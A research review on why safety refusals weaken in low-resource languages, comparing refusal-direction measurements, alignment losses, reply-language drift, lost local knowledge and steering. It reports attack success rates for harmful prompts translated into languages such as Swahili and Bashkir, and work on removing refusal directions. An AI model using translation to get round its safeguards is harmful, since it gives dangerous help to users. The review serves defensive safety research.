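Oppong, Sahil and colleagues come close to measuring the gap itself in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, which gives a vector r for each language. For Swahili, they then compute

retained component = 100 × (r_English · r_Swahili) / (r_English · r_English)

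An offset cancels out in the subtraction, so in the earlier example Swahili with an offset retains 100%, while Swahili with a smaller gap retains 25%. The correction restores refusals if the language retains at least 50%. The table shows the percentages at layer 16 for literal translations of harmful prompts.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
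| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Taken at face value, these figures mean that the gap has almost vanished everywhere except in Swahili on Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. On Qwen, a retained component of −1.1% means that harmful Swahili prompts score slightly lower on average than harmless ones. Yet in Balani and Panda's easy test, a classifier trained on English separated harmful from harmless Swahili prompts on the same model with an AUC of 0.991.

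The most likely explanation is the choice of harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a different dataset than the African-language ones, and the two sets are not translations of each other. The harmless Twi text, for instance, comes from a collection of translated sentences. The vector r therefore mixes the effect of harm with differences in subject and style between datasets. Suppose Swahili differs from English only by an offset, so that harmful prompts score 1.5 and translations of the harmless English prompts score −2.5. The gap is 4, the same as in English, so the true retained component is 100%. If the researchers instead use other harmless Swahili prompts that score 1, they measure a gap of 0.5 and a retained component of 12.5%.

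*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) avoids this problem by using translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in every language. It follows up on *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which found that removing the English refusal direction suppresses refusals in many other languages. Ivanova tested Qwen 2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with English and Yoruba for comparison. The last column of the table is a silhouette score, which here measures how well the hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups.

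| Language | Harmful prompts not refused (%) | After adding the English direction (%) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

Adding the English direction moves every prompt by the same amount, much as removing an offset would. This restored nearly all refusals in Belarusian, but the model still failed to refuse more than 40% of harmful prompts in Bashkir and Tajik. Harmful and harmless prompts also separate poorly in those two languages, which is consistent with a smaller gap between the two kinds of prompt. The refusal results cover only harmful prompts, so we don't know how many harmless ones the model refused after the addition.

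The separation scores come from a single layer, and the best layer may differ between languages. At layer 30, the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one, but the two are more similar around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction is closest to the English one around layers 20 to 25. Mistranslation may also account for some of the poor separation, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, not of the three languages themselves.

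Low-resource languages probably have both an offset and a smaller gap, in proportions that depend on the language and the model. Belarusian seems to have mostly an offset, so aligning on benign text has a good chance of helping. In Bashkir, Tajik and probably Amharic, the gap seems to have shrunk, so benign text is less likely to be enough. Swahili is harder to judge, because its AUC is high on easy tests and much lower on hard ones.

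### Where language and safety overlap

Alignment removes a language's offset only if the difference between the languages has a component along the harmfulness direction v. Let d be the average hidden state of harmless English sentences minus that of their Swahili translations. Adding d to every Swahili hidden state changes every harmfulness score by v · d. If v is (1, 0) and d is (2.5, 6), every score rises by 2.5. If d is (0, 6.5), the languages are just as far apart, but adding d doesn't change any score.

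Upadhyaya and Sikdar measured a related kind of overlap with their sparse autoencoders. In each language, they took the five features that best predict a harmful answer and the five that best identify the language. They calculated the cosine similarity between each harm feature and the closest language feature. In the last third of the layers, this similarity averaged 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.34 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and only about 0.1 on Gemma 2 9B. The maximum was 0.57, for Hindi on Qwen.

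A loss that removes language differences in the late layers of Llama or Qwen would probably change safety behaviour, even if all the training text were harmless. It is uncertain whether the model would become more or less safe, and the model might also stop answering in the user's language.

Two of their experiments suggest that the overlap is partly avoidable. At layer 18 of Llama, where safety and language features barely overlap in German, they strengthened five features linked to safe answers. Harmful answers fell by 12 percentage points, the share of lines in German fell by about 6 points, and 92% of the answers remained fully fluent. In a follow-up to their Vietnamese experiment, they used only safety features at right angles to the language features. The answers stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by a relative 12.4% instead of 20.4%. Some of the original safety gain may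 have come from the change of language.

These results apply only loosely to Swahili or Amharic, because the experiments included no low-resource languages.

### When alignment helps a decision

Refusing requires a decision about a whole prompt, much as topic classification requires one about a whole sentence. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze tested how alignment on harmless text affects topic classification. They aligned the encoder XLM-R on ordinary parallel text in four language pairs, three of which included Kazakh, using up to 100,000 sentences per pair. They then trained it on English topic-classification examples and tested it in nine languages.

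The effect of alignment depended on how much of the encoder the English training could change. When training changed every layer, accuracy was 88% without alignment and within about a point of that after alignment with a contrastive loss on whole sentences. When training changed only the final classification layer, accuracy was 72% without alignment. Aligning with the sentence loss raised it by 10 to 15 points, and aligning with only a loss on individual tokens lowered it by 6 to 20 points.

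Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, the parameter changes that each kind of training would make. The gradients for sentence alignment and topic classification tended to point in similar directions. The gradients for alignment and part-of-speech tagging, which labels single words, were often at right angles or opposed. Accordingly, when training updated the whole encoder, tagging accuracy changed by only −3 to +4 points.

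For safety, this suggests using a sentence-level loss and being careful with any training that follows. Safety training that updates every layer might gain nothing from the earlier alignment. The large gains came when Veitsman and colleagues trained a new classification layer on the aligned vectors, so the closest equivalent would be to align a model first and then train a classifier on English to detect harmful prompts. The later layers of a finished chatbot learned to turn hidden states into refusals before alignment, so they may respond differently to the hidden states that alignment has changed.

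### Harms with no English counterpart

Some harmful requests involve a local extremist group, a regional atrocity or a slur that few people outside one community know. If the model answers the English version of such a request because it doesn't connect the name with harm, it will also answer a perfectly aligned Swahili version.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag built a test of such requests for *How I Aligned Your Model*. They replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labelled blanks, translated the templates, and had a language model fill the blanks either with general terms or with people, groups and events from the local culture. The table shows ASR in percent on prompts derived from HarmBench, averaged over up to 60 languages for the translated and localized versions.

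| Model | English original | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 |

Localized prompts succeeded less often than translated ones on seven of the eight models tested, including three with rates below 2% that are not in the table. The researchers localized a prompt only where a local name fitted it, so the two averages cover different mixes of requests and don't show that models are safer on local harms in general. Localized prompts also exposed some failures that the translated versions missed.

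The table also shows that Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the English originals but 5.3% of the translations. Making its other languages behave more like English could therefore make them less safe on these requests.

Differences in wording alone seem to matter less. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers rewrite translated harmful prompts in more natural, locally familiar terms. The vectors r for the literal and rewritten versions were almost parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. If alignment helps with literal translations, it would probably help with the rewritten versions too.

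### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would start from one model and train copies of it that differ only in their sentence pairs:

1. Benign pairs, such as encyclopedia sentences in English and Swahili.
2. Harmful pairs, made of harmful prompts and their translations, without any answers.
3. Mixed pairs, half benign and half harmful.
4. Shuffled pairs, which match each benign English sentence with the translation of a different one.

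Another copy should train on the same ordinary loss without alignment, to show how much the extra training alone changes. In every run, the English vectors should come from a frozen copy of the original model.

The shuffled pairs can separate an offset from a smaller gap. For unrelated sentences x in English and y in Swahili, the average squared distance between their vectors is

average of ‖x − y‖² = ‖mean of x − mean of y‖² + spread of x + spread of y

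where the spread is the average squared distance of the vectors from their own mean. A squared-distance loss on shuffled pairs can therefore bring the averages of the two languages together, but it can't teach the model which sentences share a meaning. It also rewards a smaller spread in Swahili, so the ordinary loss has to prevent collapse. If the usual cause of missing refusals is an offset along the harmfulness direction, the shuffled pairs should bring many refusals back.

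| Training pairs | Harmful Swahili prompts refused, if the cause is an offset | Harmful Swahili prompts refused, if the cause is a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | More | About the same, unless harmless text also widens the gap |
| Harmful | More | More, perhaps with many false refusals |
| Mixed | More | More, with fewer false refusals than harmful pairs alone |
| Shuffled | More | About the same |

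If benign pairs work and shuffled pairs don't, the benefit must come from matching meanings and not from moving the average.

Besides harmful prompts, the test needs plainly harmless prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous, and it should count garbled answers separately from refusals. Native speakers should check the prompts. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so automatic labels would make false refusals look more common than they are. Measuring the harmfulness scores before and after training would also show directly whether the offset or the gap had changed.

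Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B would be good models for testing this, because Gemma usually refuses when a prompt's harmfulness score is high and Qwen often doesn't. The test languages should include Swahili, Amharic and at least one low-resource language outside the training data. With the 572 harmful test prompts that Aziz and colleagues used, a refusal rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a few repeated training runs would be enough to detect a gain of 10 points.

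## What the model loses in each language

An alignment loss can make a model safer in Swahili and still leave Swahili speakers worse off. The model may start to reply in English, answer knowledge questions less accurately, or give answers that are right in the United States but wrong in Kenya, and refusal tests don't detect any of these problems.

### Replies in the wrong language

After training with the multilingual consistency (MLC) loss at the final layer, Bu and colleagues' model sometimes answered low-resource prompts in English. They don't report exactly how often, but they give examples. In one, the model was asked in Swahili which country it would choose if it had to bomb one. The original model named Kenya and went on in garbled Swahili about maize and cooking. The trained model replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili, and asked the user to rephrase it "in English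 or another language". In another, the trained model was asked in Bengali how to send anthrax by post. It declined in English, but it took the question to be about email and didn't recognize the word for gloves.

These replies suggest that the model understood little of the prompts. Training may not have caused this, since the original Swahili reply made no sense either. The switch to English is easier to attribute to the loss. The last prompt token's final vector determines how the answer starts, so it must encode both the decision to refuse and the language of the refusal.

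As a simple illustration, suppose this vector has two numbers. The first is positive for refusing and negative for complying, and the second is positive for Swahili and negative for English. The model chooses between three openings:

- "I'm", which starts an English refusal and scores the first number minus the second.
- "Siwezi" ("I can't"), which starts a Swahili refusal and scores the sum of the two.
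- "Ili" ("in order to"), which starts a set of instructions in Swahili and scores the second number minus the first.

| Final vector | "I'm" | "Siwezi" | "Ili" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt: (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Swahili prompt before training: (−1, 2) | −3 | 1 | 3 |
| Swahili prompt, only the decision changed: (2, 2) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Swahili prompt, matched to English: (2, −2) | 4 | 0 | −4 |

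Getting the model to refuse in Swahili requires changing only the first number. A loss that pulls the whole Swahili vector towards the English one changes both numbers, so the model refuses in English. The rest of the answer then tends to be in English too, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The MLC loss compares vectors after a learned projection, which could in principle discard the language information. But training does not reward this, because the only answers in the training data are in English.

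An English reply still counts as safe because the judge isn't instructed to consider the language of the answer. On MultiJail, a reply that asks the user to rephrase the question also counts as safe because it contains nothing unsafe, and even labeling it "invalid" wouldn't raise the attack success rate (ASR).

An English refusal hinders someone seeking harmful instructions as much as a Swahili one does. The language matters more to someone who writes about suicide and can't read the reply. It also matters more to people with harmless questions if the model answers those in English too. Bu and colleagues did not test which language their model uses for harmless requests.

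Models also drift into English when trained without an alignment loss. In *Focusing on Language* (2025), Mistral-7B wrote English summaries of articles in other languages, even when the prompt was in the article's language. The suggested cause is that English dominates pretraining. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. Switching off 1% to 5% of those linked to English raised the share of summaries in the right language to 100%. The test used 100 articles in each of Spanish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Japanese and Thai, and did not involve refusals.

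### Reply language and safety in Llama 8B and 70B

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured reply language and safety together. They used DPO to teach versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to refuse again after other developers had removed the refusal direction. Their dataset, RefusEU, has 2,889 training prompts and 1,400 test prompts in each of 12 European languages. They class Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Their method was ordinary preference training on written refusals, with no loss term for the difference between translations.

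The table shows the averages for the six low-resource languages, in percent.

| Training languages | 8B: ASR | 8B: replies in the prompt's language | 70B: ASR | 70B: replies in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.99 | 84.4 | 68.69 | 99.9 |
| All 12 | 5.98 | 70.3 | 0.77 | 99.8 |
| Six high-resource | 3.85 | 69.3 | 5.18 | 99.9 |
| English only | 3.29 | 49.1 | 9.06 | 99.9 |
| All except English | 2.89 | 63.9 | 2.86 | 99.9 |

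(The paper prints 47.3% and 69.9% for the 8B replies in the last two rows, but its figures for the individual languages average 49.1% and 63.9%.)

After training on English alone, the 8B model looks safer than the 70B model in these languages, but about half of its replies are in the wrong language. The 70B model kept replying in the user's language but still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian prompts. Much of the 8B model's apparent safety transfer may therefore be refusals in English.

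Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. These are the results on Slovak prompts after training on each of the six high-resource languages.

| Training language | Replies in Slovak (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6 | 1.87 |
| German | 10.0 | 4.40 |
| English | 23.4 | 3.63 |
| Spanish | 31.2 | 8.36 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 23.71 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 25.32 |

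The model was generally less safe the more often it replied in Slovak, but training on Slovak itself was an exception. It did better on both measures than training on Lithuanian, with 48.1% of replies in Slovak rather than 5.1%, and an attack success rate of 5.00% rather than 12.32%. Written refusals in a language therefore seem to help the model refuse in that language.

After training on German refusals, the model answered only 17.0% of German prompts in German but 99.8% of English prompts in English, so it didn't simply copy the language of its training data. The 8B model probably has a strong tendency to refuse in English, which refusal training in any language can trigger.

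Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that enforcing the reply language can make smaller models such as Llama 8B less safe. NASK, the Polish research institute where two of them work, repeats this in its summary of the project. But the researchers describe no experiment in which they enforced the language, so the conclusion seems to rest on comparisons between training sets, like the ones above. Of the four training sets, the one with all 12 languages gave the 70B model its lowest average ASR, 0.47%, but gave the 8B model its highest, 3.52%. NASK incorrectly reports that it gave the lowest average for both models.

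The results for the 70B model show that a model can be safe and still answer in the user's language, but a ranking by ASR alone can favour a model that usually replies in another language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest average ASR of the released models in the comparison, at 0.98%. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, and only about 10% of its replies to non-English prompts were in the prompt's language.

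### Rewarding the right output language

One remedy is to align meaning in the middle of the model and check the language at the end. Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, do this by rewarding a model's answers instead of adding a loss on its prompts. For a Russian prompt, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes ten answers to the Russian prompt and several to its English translation.
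2. At the middle layer, the program computes the average cosine similarity r between a Russian-prompt answer and the English answers. A high r means that the answer has much the same content.
3. At the final layer, it compares the answer with an average vector for Russian text and one for English text. The difference between the two similarities, φ, is positive if the answer looks more like Russian.
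4. It combines the two into a reward, pairs answers with higher and lower rewards, and trains the model on the pairs with DPO.

With the settings in the paper, the reward is

reward = r / (1 + exp(−0.5 (φ − r)))

Suppose an English answer has r = 0.9 and φ = −0.4, and a Russian answer has r = 0.7 and φ = 0.4. The English answer scores higher on similarity alone because it is closer to other English answers. But the full reward is 0.309 for the English answer and 0.324 for the Russian one, so training favors the Russian answer.

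Tran and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3 8B in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. They ran two rounds of training, with and without the language factor. The reply-language figures below are averages over the four languages other than English. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, after correcting for length.

| Reward | Replies in the right language (%) | Win rate, five languages (%) | Multilingual MMLU (%) |
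|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.8 | 12.3 | 53.5 |
| Similarity only, round 1 | 38.2 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Similarity only, round 2 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| With language factor, round 1 | 84.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 |
| With language factor, round 2 | 88.6 | 19.1 | 55.1 |

When training rewarded similarity to English without checking the reply's language, the model almost completely lost its ability to reply in the other four languages. With the check, it replied in the right language more often than before training.

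Researchers who measure side effects with Multilingual MMLU, shown in the last column, can miss a model's failure to reply in the right language. The test is multiple-choice, so a model can do well without writing a word in the language of the question. The score rose even for the model that had nearly stopped using the right language. AI judges can miss this failure too. On a set of open-ended conversations in Russian, GPT-4o gave the similarity-only model 8.18 out of 10 after the first round and the model with the language factor 7.96. Only 30% of the first model's replies were in Russian, compared with 71% of the second's.

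Tran and colleagues didn't test refusals, and their five languages all have plenty of training text. Their method can only choose among answers the model already writes, so it may do little for Qwen 2.5 7B in Swahili, where few of the answers are coherent.

AlignX, a method by Mengyu Bu and colleagues, similarly trains different layers with different objectives, using a contrastive loss in the middle layers and a language classifier at the end. Adding both losses did little harm to translation, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100. For each of five models, the average score was between 0.2 points lower and 1.0 point higher than with the same training without the two losses.

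### Knowledge in other languages

The table shows how several versions of Bu and colleagues' MLC training affected Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU, which is in English, and MMMLU-lite, which covers 14 languages. It also gives the average safety rate. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Safety rate | MMLU, English | MMMLU-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.55 | 76.37 | 55.16 |
| DPO on English | 66.44 | 76.22 | 54.59 |
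| DPO + MLC | 95.94 | 76.30 | 52.66 |
| … with translations from an open model, NLLB | 96.83 | 76.26 | 47.81 |
| … with an autoencoder instead of the linear projection | 83.17 | 76.54 | 47.37 |
| … without the projection | 98.11 | 76.55 | 47.35 |
| … with a pairwise cosine loss instead | 98.05 | 76.17 | 45.92 |
| … with 30% of the translations damaged | 96.56 | 76.43 | 45.84 |

The standard method lowered multilingual knowledge scores by 2.5 points, and DPO on English alone accounts for about 0.6 of those points. The loss was similar in the five languages with MLC training (2.7 points) and the nine without it (2.4 points). English accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original in every version, so a developer who tested only in English would miss the loss.

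A stricter constraint made the model slightly safer but did much more harm to its knowledge. The cosine loss lowered accuracy by 9.2 points instead of 2.5, and removing the projection lowered it by 7.8. Most of the 7.8-point drop came from languages outside the MLC training, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points, compared with 4.6 in the trained ones. The loss did not include vectors for the untrained languages, so the change must have reached them through shared parameters.

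However, more damage to the model doesn't always make it safer. The autoencoder, a small network that compresses and approximately reconstructs the hidden state, had the lowest safety rate of the MLC versions, and its knowledge score was no better than that of training without a projection.

Translation quality had the most uneven effect on knowledge and safety. Replacing GPT-4o's translations with NLLB's lowered knowledge by a further 4.9 points and raised the safety rate by 0.9. Bu and colleagues suggest that safety is a broad property of a request and survives a poor translation, while knowledge depends on finer distinctions. This is a particular problem for low-resource languages, because their translations are usually the worst and the safety rate doesn't reflect the lost knowledge.

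Gemma 2 9B behaved differently, with its MMMLU-lite score rising from 49.25% to 54.61% after MLC training. Most of the gain was in untrained languages, where its score rose from 48.05% to 55.20%, while its English score fell slightly, from 74.34% to 73.58%. Bu and colleagues think Gemma's multilingual representations are more robust than Qwen's. That might explain why its overall score didn't fall, but not why it rose so much. Gemma also started six points below Qwen, which is odd if its representations are more robust. The original Gemma may have had trouble with the test's format in some languages, in which case part of the gain would come from following instructions better, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

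### Using a softer constraint

Some of Qwen's loss is avoidable. Bu and colleagues varied the weight λ on the MLC loss from 0 to 1. The safety rate and agreement between languages rose with the weight and peaked at around 0.8. Multilingual knowledge was better than the original model's at weights of 0.2 to 0.4, and declined at 0.8 and above. A moderate weight may therefore avoid the loss of knowledge, but the model is less safe than at 0.8.

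Raising the temperature also made the model safer but less accurate in other languages, so Bu and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a compromise. Moving the loss to the middle-to-late layers is another compromise.

The experiments changed these settings one at a time and only on Qwen 2.5 7B. Nobody seems to have tested a moderate weight, an earlier layer and good translations together. Exam questions also cover only part of what a model does. For example, contrastive alignment at a middle layer slightly reduced accuracy at finding names in long passages in the languages with task training.

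### Answers that should differ by place

Some questions have different right answers in different places. A model should give the same answer in every language when asked what percentage of the human body is water, but not when asked for the emergency number. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou asked whether alignment makes a model worse at questions whose answers vary by place.

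They place each method on a "transfer-localization plane", a graph with two axes:

- Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, which has academic questions with the same answer everywhere.
- Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEND, which has questions about everyday life in particular countries.

Both changes are relative to the model before alignment. A model moves straight up if the method improves shared knowledge and leaves local answers intact, and it moves left if the method replaces local answers with foreign ones.

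BLEND's questions normally name a country. Han and colleagues removed the name with an AI model, so that the only clue to the place was the language. A question in Greek should then get the answer for Greece. They tested Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic, with about 20,000 local questions in each, and compared four methods:

- Multilingual instruction tuning (MIST) fine-tunes the model on 6,000 English instructions and answers, translated into all six languages.
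- MidAlign, the method of Liu and Niehues, alternates fine-tuning on the same data with a contrastive loss at the middle layer.
- Cross-lingual optimization (CLO) trains the model to prefer an answer in the language of the prompt over the same answer in another language.
- English steering trains nothing. It adds the average difference between English and non-English hidden states at layer 20 while the model is running.

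| Method | Global MMLU (%) | Transfer (points) | BLEND (%) | Localization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.86 | – | 47.64 | – |
| MIST | 59.74 | +0.9 | 46.90 | −0.7 |
| MidAlign | 61.18 | +2.3 | 44.95 | −2.7 |
| CLO | 60.79 | +1.9 | 44.28 | −3.4 |
| English steering | 59.14 | +0.3 | 47.04 | −0.6 |

On average, all four methods improved the model's shared knowledge but reduced its local knowledge, and the two with the largest gains also had the largest losses. For MidAlign and CLO, the loss was larger than the gain.

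The losses vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. MidAlign lowered BLEND accuracy by 6.1 points in Greek and 4.5 in Arabic, but by only 0.5 in Chinese and 0.2 in Spanish. CLO lowered it by 7.2 points in Arabic. CLO explicitly rewards answers in the language of the prompt, yet it did the most damage to local knowledge, so answering in the right language is not enough to preserve that knowledge.

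About 40% of the BLEND questions include an option that is correct for the United States or Britain. As training went on, models trained with MIST, MidAlign or CLO gave less accurate local answers and chose the American or British option more often for questions in other languages.

Comparing MIST with MidAlign nearly isolates the effect of the contrastive loss, since both use the same instruction data. MidAlign, which adds the loss, scored 1.4 points higher on transfer and 2.0 points lower on localization. But its peak learning rate was also ten times as high as MIST's, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

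Han and colleagues also use the language of a question as a proxy for the user's country. They count the answer for Spain as correct in Spanish and the answer for Algeria as correct in Arabic, but those answers would be wrong for users in Mexico or Egypt. The safest reply to a question about emergency numbers might be to ask where the user is, which can't earn credit on a multiple-choice test.

None of the four methods is a safety method, and there seems to be no similar test of the MLC loss. There is reason to expect the MLC loss to weaken local knowledge, because this knowledge turned out to depend on deep layers and the loss normally acts on the deepest one.

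### Steering shared and local knowledge at different layers

Han and colleagues then tried to recover the local answers without retraining. They ran 100 BLEND questions through the model with and without the name of the country, and averaged the difference:

v = average of [ h(question with the country) − h(question without it) ]

Here h is the hidden state at a chosen layer. Adding a multiple of v to the hidden state of a new question pushes the model towards the kind of answer it gives when it has information about the place.

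Adding this vector to the unaligned model raised BLEND accuracy by 1.1 points at layer 20 and by 7.6 points at layer 28 (of 48). At layer 28, the vector is also almost at right angles to the one for English steering, so adding one hardly moves the model along the other, whereas at layer 20 the two interfere.

Their remedy, "surgical steering", adds the English vector at layer 20 and the local vector at layer 28.

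| Model | Global MMLU (%): before → after | BLEND (%): before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned | 58.86 → 59.39 | 47.64 → 55.44 |
| MIST | 59.74 → 60.07 | 46.90 → 54.37 |
| CLO | 60.79 → 60.97 | 44.28 → 50.94 |

Steering improved every model on both tests, so the models must have retained much of their local knowledge after alignment. Nearly all of the BLEND gain came from the local vector. Used alone at layer 28, it brought the unaligned model to 55.27%.

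Steering did not undo the effect of alignment. CLO started 3.4 points below the unaligned model on BLEND and ended 4.5 points below it. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently erases some cultural knowledge. That is possible, but one steering vector's failure to recover this knowledge doesn't prove that it is gone.

The gains may also be smaller in practice, because the vector comes from the same kind of questions as the test. A vector computed from questions that name Greece may simply encode that the user is in Greece. A developer who knows the user's country could put it in the prompt instead.

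### Fluency

A model can reply in the right language with the right facts and still write badly. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this with 50 short writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency and for task completion. After refusal training in all 12 languages, Llama 70B's average task completion score fell from 4.15 to 3.31 in the six low-resource languages, although its knowledge scores hardly changed.

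The scores for the 8B model are hard to trust. Before training, its fluency and task scores are identical to two decimal places in all six low-resource languages, which suggests a copying error. Still, in these languages, translating the task into English and the answer back gave better results than letting the 8B model answer directly, even for the standard Llama model with its original safety training. For a small model that refuses well only in English, translating its replies may take fewer resources than further alignment.

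Fewer studies use human judgments. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model in several ways from the same starting point and had five native speakers compare how fluent the resulting models were. In 67.5% of comparisons, the speakers preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers to one fine-tuned on machine-translated answers. Even small amounts of translated text reduced fluency. The AI judge that supplied the rewards only had to understand Norwegian, not write it well.

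This counts in favour of methods that train on translated prompts but not on translated answers, such as the MLC loss, and of on-policy self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own text. But Samuel and colleagues started from a model that already wrote Norwegian well after extensive pretraining on it, whereas Qwen 2.5 7B has no such fluency in Swahili to preserve. There also appears to be no published test in which native speakers judge a model's writing before and after training with a parallel-prompt loss.
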